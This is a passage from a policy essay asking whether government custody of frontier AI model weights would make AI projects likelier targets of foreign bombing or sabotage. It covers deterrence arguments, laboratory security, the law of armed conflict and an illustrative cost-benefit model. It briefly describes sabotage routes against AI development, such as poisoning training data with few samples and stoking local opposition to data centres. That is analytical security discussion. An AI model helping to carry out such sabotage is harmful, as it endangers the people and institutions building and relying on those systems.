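Fearon may be wrong about what superintelligence could do, and a frightened government might not believe him even if he is right. But a government that bombed a nuclear power's data centre would risk immediate nuclear war to avoid a danger that might never materialise. Covert sabotage carries less of that risk, so rivals are much more likely to try it. They could sabotage several sites for years, as happened in Iran, without anyone acknowledging an attack.

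An advanced project in a country without nuclear weapons would be less safe. For example, the large AI campus that the UAE is planning would be within range of Iran's missiles. The United States might respond to an attack on behalf of the American companies involved, but Iran has already bombed Amazon's data centres in the UAE despite that risk.

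## What state custody of model weights would change

At the end of 2026, private companies still hold the weights of the leading American models. But the US government has gained a large say in who may use them, and some writers want it to run the most advanced project itself. Government custody could make an attack more tempting, because a project might look more military and have its chips gathered in one place, but it could also discourage attackers through better guards and a greater risk of retaliation.

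### Control without custody

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that the order describes this as voluntary. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 later that month, only a small group of partners could use it at first, and the government approved access "customer by customer", according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026).

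*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that Congress has not explicitly authorized. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

The security services have also become more involved. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in October Trump put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force started with a 120-day clock and told AI laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes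 a second body, at the Justice Department, whose tasks include protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states. The companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

None of these measures transfers the weights to the government. Officials can test a model on the company's own servers and delay its release without having a copy. OpenAI's contract to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified systems may put some working copies on government machines, but the company would still keep its own.

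Governments are also moving towards part-ownership. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, says that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, and that India may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam. Kalash considers this the start of nationalisation. A 5 per cent stake would give a government a legal claim on some of the profits, but not custody of any weights.

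### Proposals for a state-run project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* proposes a supporting role for the Army. Much of the construction would remain commercial, but soldiers would help companies build data centres and power supplies, and teams of counter-intelligence and cyber specialists would help protect them.

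Others want the government to take over completely. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to oligarchs. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both government control and ownership, and says that people make the same case for central management after every major technological revolution.

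Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government started and oversaw the entire Manhattan Project, whereas companies developed today's AI. That difference affects the danger of attack. The government built its bomb plants in secret, during a war, on soil its enemies could hardly reach. To take custody of the leading AI models now, it would have to take weights, chips and staff from well-known companies, and rivals could watch it happen.

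### How military the project would look

Hendrycks and colleagues give the best-known warning against a government project. They imagine the United States using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to send AI chips to a desert compound where researchers openly aim to build superintelligence and gain a "strategic monopoly". They warn that satellites could easily spot the compound, missiles could hit it, and China would not wait quietly to see whether the project succeeded. China might treat the project as a severe provocation even if it never produced superintelligence.

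Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Suggests Countries Could Engage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)* notes that two of the proposal's three authors had a commercial interest in defence. Eric Schmidt's company White Stork was developing autonomous drones, and Alexandr Wang's Scale AI had just signed a Pentagon contract. Both might prefer that the government buy AI from companies rather than build its own. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, though it doesn't show that it is wrong.

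The argument's main weakness is that most of it also applies to private projects. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects" to build superintelligence. If China fears what superintelligence would let the United States do, it has a reason to sabotage those projects now, since the US government could demand the finished model from whichever company built it. Under their theory of deterrence, any project that threatens a rival's survival is also a likely target, whoever runs it.

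A rival could still learn something about American intentions from a government takeover. A company may want superintelligence mainly to make money, but a government that seizes the leading laboratories and announces that it wants a monopoly on power has made its aim fairly clear. The announcement would probably alarm China more than the change of custody. A government could take over the weights to stop a reckless company from releasing them, and say so, but a suspicious rival might not believe it.

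The American government has already sent much of this signal without taking custody. *Trump, mossa strategica*, in the Italian newspaper Il Giornale, interpreted Clayton's appointment as placing superintelligence among the country's strategic capabilities, and compared it to Franklin Roosevelt's 1942 decision to entrust the atomic bomb to the military. The historian Adam Tooze notes that the White House itself has linked its Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme, to the Manhattan Project. Developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing to the programme, according to the Townhall opinion article *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). Chinese officials who follow American news have probably already concluded that Washington sees advanced AI as a source of national power. They would therefore learn less from a transfer of the weights to a government building than they would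 have in 2024.

Custody could also help a government reassure its rivals. A government that held the weights could let inspectors in and make commitments about what it would do with the model, whereas a company cannot promise Beijing how the American army will behave. But governments tend to keep inspectors away from military sites, as Syria did at Al Kibar.

### Ypsilanti and the Los Alamos data centre

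People who live near a planned data centre may also fear that military use will make it a target. The University of Michigan plans to build a $1.25 billion data centre in Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The laboratory confirmed in January 2026 that it would use the centre for weapons research. In March the township's attorney, Douglas Winters, told a public meeting that the university and the laboratory had "put a big bulls eye target on this entire township", according to 404 Media's *Tiny Township Fears Iran Drone Strikes Because of New Nuclear Weapons Datacenter*.

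Winters stressed that this was "not a commercial datacenter" and that it would do the modelling for nuclear weapons. He cited Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres as evidence of the danger. But those centres were commercial, so the strikes suggest that an ordinary data centre in the township could become a target too. They were also within easy range of Iran, unlike Michigan. A country able to hit Ypsilanti with missiles, such as Russia or China, would do so only in an enormous war, when the township would face many other dangers.

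Winters's fear is more reasonable if the danger comes from sabotage or from drones launched inside the United States. Even then, the centre's use would attract an attacker, rather than public ownership. The University of Michigan is public, but nobody at the meeting seems to have worried about its other buildings.

The residents also had more ordinary objections, including noise, pollution, water and electricity prices. One suggested blocking the substations that the local power company would have to build for the centre. A foreign government might find such opposition useful. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes research by the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory on how rival countries could weaken each other's AI. One method is to amplify public anger about data centres.

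The dispute also shows a difficulty with advice to build AI data centres far from cities. Karen Lovejoy Roe, a township trustee, asked why Los Alamos needed a data centre 1,500 miles away. Remote sites would put fewer people at risk, but developers also need power, water and a workforce.

### One site or several

Government custody would make an attack easier if it led to a single compound like the one Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. But private companies are also building very large sites. The Modern War Institute lists plans for an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana, and says such campuses "concentrate enormous economic and military value into a handful of fixed sites". If a government took over one of these companies and left its chips in place, they would be no easier to hit.

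Merging several companies would be more dangerous. Suppose that five companies are close to building the same kind of model and an attacker has a 70 per cent chance of disabling any one of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance of disabling all five is about 17 per cent. If the government merges the five in one compound, a single attack has a 70 per cent chance of disabling them all.

Five companies probably give less protection than this suggests, because they buy many of the same chips and use much of the same software. A saboteur who found a flaw in one company's systems might find it in the others. An attacker who feared only the leading company would also not need to stop all five.

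AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes the opposite of a single state project. It would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. It also proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing capacity. If dozens of companies had similar models, a rival would gain very little by disabling one of them.

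A state project can use several sites. The Manhattan Project had separate sites at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos, though each did different work and could not easily have replaced another. CSIS mentions proposals for data centres on Army bases, and says the Energy Department considers Oak Ridge and other sites important for new data centres. A government may find it easier than a company to pay for spare sites, because it does not have to make a profit from them. The engineers training the model would still want the chips close together, though.

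### Better guards

The best argument for government custody is that companies may be unable to protect their models from a foreign state. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year studying how a national project could work. Their firm, Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They concluded that the Chinese government has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. One researcher told them of a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on all its work.

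Harris and Harris also describe how private laboratories could be sabotaged. In their scenario, China notices that a company is close to superintelligence. Chinese spies copy what they need, then secretly disrupt the company's work while Chinese companies finish the stolen model. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that this was a "very real possibility". If those professionals are right, leaving AI in private hands would not keep it safe from attack, and might make sabotage easier.

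The evidence for theft is better than the evidence for sabotage. Harris and Harris cite a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. The sabotage scenario is a forecast. Much of what they report about the laboratories comes from unnamed insiders, some of whom were in dispute with their employers over security. Their interviews are good evidence that security was poor in early 2025, but weaker evidence of what China had done to exploit it.

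Harris and Harris want the government to build a new data centre with security designed in from the start, since it is hard to add later. They admit this would take years. Data centres depend on Chinese components, some of which a manufacturer could have altered for spying or sabotage, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Guards would not help against a faulty power controller already installed in the building. Their plan would also have the project disrupt similar projects in rival countries. A rival that learned of this would have a strong reason to attack first, which could undo much of the safety gained from the guards.

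Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone can stop the most capable states from stealing model weights, so they recommend protecting the weights from terrorists and disloyal employees instead. More than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Excluding these people would slow American research and send much of its talent abroad. A rival that wanted to delay the United States would then get some of that delay without an attack.

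Better security against theft of the weights could make an attack more likely, because a rival that can steal them can keep up without attacking. If the United States stopped the theft but left its data centres exposed to sabotage, it would remove the rival's safer option and leave the violent one. Harris and Harris could reasonably answer that a country should not let others steal its most important technology to keep them calm. But it would be sensible to improve protection against sabotage before, or along with, protection against theft.

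The government can also provide much of this protection without taking custody. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that laboratory security should be a national responsibility, not a private business decision. Intelligence agencies could warn companies about particular spies, help them vet staff and test their defences. This would be cheaper and quicker than building a state laboratory, but officials would find it harder to insist on precautions that slowed the companies down. A former OpenAI researcher, who said he was only guessing, told Harris and Harris that the company did not care much about poor security because it expected only a mild penalty from the government and feared falling behind.

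Government custody is not proof against theft either. The NSA file that linked fast16 to American intelligence became public because somebody had stolen it.

### Retaliation for an attack on a state laboratory

Government custody probably adds little to the threat of retaliation when the weights are held on a country's own soil. The Modern War Institute expects that being on home soil will protect American and Chinese data centres from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks", and this would be true whoever owned the buildings.

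State custody might matter more abroad. If Iran hit a data centre in the UAE where American soldiers were guarding American model weights, the strike would probably kill some of the soldiers, and an American president would find their deaths much harder to ignore than damage to Amazon's property.

The threat of retaliation is a weaker deterrent to sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it. Secrecy could also make it easier for a government to ignore an attack. A company whose service fails has to explain the failure to its customers, but a government can hide months of spoiled work at a secret laboratory. Silence could give leaders a way to avoid a wider war, as it did in Syria in 2007, but it could also persuade the saboteur that trying again carries little risk.

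### When a data centre is a military objective

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, limits attacks to military objectives, which it defines without reference to ownership. An object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

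Nature covers objects that are inherently military, such as tanks and barracks. Location covers places an army needs to hold or cross. Use means what an object does now, and purpose means what its owner intends it to do in future. Use and purpose matter most for AI, since a data centre is not inherently military.

China and Russia have ratified the protocol and the United States, Israel and Iran have not, but most governments accept the basic definition as binding on everyone. The definition governs how states fight and gives them no right to start a war, so a preventive attack on a rival's military data centre would still need a justification under the UN Charter.

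Ioannis Kalpouzos, a lawyer and visiting professor at Harvard, told The Intercept that under this definition an enemy may target a data centre used solely or mainly for military work. Microsoft, for example, reserves two of its cloud regions for the Pentagon, with data centres in Des Moines and Northern Virginia. Those buildings would be easier to justify as targets than most government offices, even though a private company runs them.

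Shared buildings are harder to classify. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, of the Asser Institute in The Hague, said that on the dominant view a whole building can become a military objective once part of it makes an effective contribution to military action. An attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. According to the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, the attacker must also hit only the part of the data centre that holds the military servers, if that is possible.

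Training is also hard to classify. Amazon's data centre in Indiana helped to build Claude, a model that the American military reportedly used to speed up air strikes on Iran. Kalpouzos said this past work would not be enough to make the building a target. It could become one if engineers were using it to improve a model the military was using in operations.

The table applies these principles to some typical wartime cases. The classifications are approximate because each depends on facts an attacker may not know.

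| Data centre | Owner | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud centre with only civilian customers | Company | Civilian |
| Computing centre for medical research | Public university | Civilian |
| Cloud centre reserved for an army | Company | Military objective |
| Cloud centre shared by an army and civilians | Company | Possibly a military objective, with limits on civilian harm |
| Laboratory improving a model that an army is using | Government or company | Military objective |
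| Laboratory training a model for possible military use later | Government or company | Disputed |

The last row matters most for preventive attacks. An attacker would have to show that the laboratory's owner intended to put the model to military use, and that destroying it now offered a definite advantage rather than a hoped-for one. Custody could serve as evidence of that intent. If a defence ministry took over the laboratory, its lawyers would find it hard to argue that the model was meant for civilian use. A civilian ministry would have a better case.

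Moving military AI from commercial data centres to a state laboratory would make that laboratory a clearer target, but it would also protect the civilians who had shared a building with the military systems. Castellanos-Jankiewicz suggested that mixing military and civilian computing could itself raise legal concerns because it exposes civilians to attack.

The law is less clear on model weights themselves. Lawyers disagree about whether data count as an "object". If data are not objects, deleting a civilian model might not break the rule against attacking civilian objects, provided no machinery failed as a result. If data are objects, civilian weights have the same protection as a civilian building, but an enemy may lawfully destroy the weights of a model that guides missiles. In either case, bombing the building that holds the weights is an attack on an object. Copying the weights damages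 nothing, so it would normally count as espionage.

Backup copies could weaken the legal case for destroying weights. If an army can load another copy within an hour, deleting the first gives the attacker little military advantage. The army's chips may still be a lawful target, because without them it might have nowhere to run the copy.

### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how the advantages and drawbacks of custody could combine. Suppose a rival attacks if its expected gain exceeds its expected loss. The gain is the chance of success, multiplied by the months of delay a successful attack would cause and by the value the rival places on each month. The loss includes the risk of retaliation. Both are measured in arbitrary units.

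| Project | Chance of success | Months of delay | Value per month | Expected gain | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 30 | 40 | No attack |
| State-held, in one place | 0.7 | 6 | 15 | 63 | 60 | Attack |
| State-held and hardened | 0.3 | 6 | 15 | 27 | 60 | No attack |

State custody raises the value to a rival of each month of delay from 10 to 15, because the rival now expects military use. The rival also expects harsher retaliation, so its expected loss from an attack rises from 40 to 60. Putting everything in one place increases the attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, which is just enough to make it worthwhile. Hardening reduces that chance to 0.3.

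In this example, a private project that the rival expects to be put to military use is in more danger than a state project with dispersed chips. If the state took custody but left the chips as dispersed as before, the gain from attacking would be 45 (0.5 × 6 × 15) and the cost 60, so the rival would not attack. If the project stayed private but the rival came to expect military use anyway, the gain would also be 45 but the cost only 40, so the rival would attack.

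Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that fortification would provoke an attack, and the numbers also help to assess that risk. At a 0.3 chance of success, the rival would attack the hardened site only if each month of delay were worth more than 33 to it. Fortification would therefore have to more than double the rival's alarm to outweigh the protection it gave. But the site would be protected only once it was finished. If the government moved everything there first and hardened it afterwards, the rival would face the numbers in the second row for years, knowing that its chances were about to get worse.

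Deniable sabotage is harder to prevent. If sabotage cost the rival only 20, with the same chance of success and the same delay, the gain of 27 would make even the hardened project worth attacking. To deter it, the defender would have to reduce the chance of success below about 0.22. Concrete does little to stop a saboteur who works inside the building, so the money might be better spent on checking staff, software and equipment.

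The numbers are invented, and the result for the state-held project at a single site is very close. If the rival valued each month at 14 instead of 15, it would not attack. The calculation also assumes that a government can estimate these quantities and acts on the result, but the governments that attacked nuclear programmes often disagreed about all of them.

### Why backups protect weights but not computing capacity

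The example assumes that every successful attack causes a six-month delay. The real delay would depend largely on what the attacker destroyed and whether the owner had a spare.

Weights are easy to back up. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single disk drive. The owner can keep encrypted copies in several cities, so a fire at one site would destroy the building but not the model. During training, engineers can also save the unfinished model regularly and send copies elsewhere, so an attack would erase only the work done since the last copy.

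Chips cannot be copied the way model weights can. Amazon's data centre in Indiana has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to the Maryland and Sandia research described by Help Net Security. A standard cabinet holds 32 processors, so this is equivalent to about 14,700 cabinets. The only full backup would be another data centre of the same size with its own power and cooling. Older data centres could not take over the work without being rebuilt, because the densest racks need liquid cooling. A company is unlikely to keep so many expensive chips idle in case the first data centre is bombed.

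If an attack left a government with its model but too few chips, it might recover faster than a company would, because it could order companies to give up some of their computing capacity. Those companies' customers would then have to wait.

Backups are also less useful against sabotage than against bombing. If a saboteur has corrupted the training data, every copy of the finished model contains the damage. The Maryland and Sandia researchers cite evidence that the number of poisoned samples needed stays nearly constant as the training set grows, so the saboteur would not need to control much of the data. The owner would have to find out when the corruption began and return to a copy from before then, losing all later training.

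State custody affects how many copies of the weights there are. A government would want to keep very few if it were worried about theft, but would want them in several places if it were worried about bombing. Encryption makes this choice easier, because a thief cannot use an encrypted copy without the key. The government would still have to back up the key and decide whom to trust with it.
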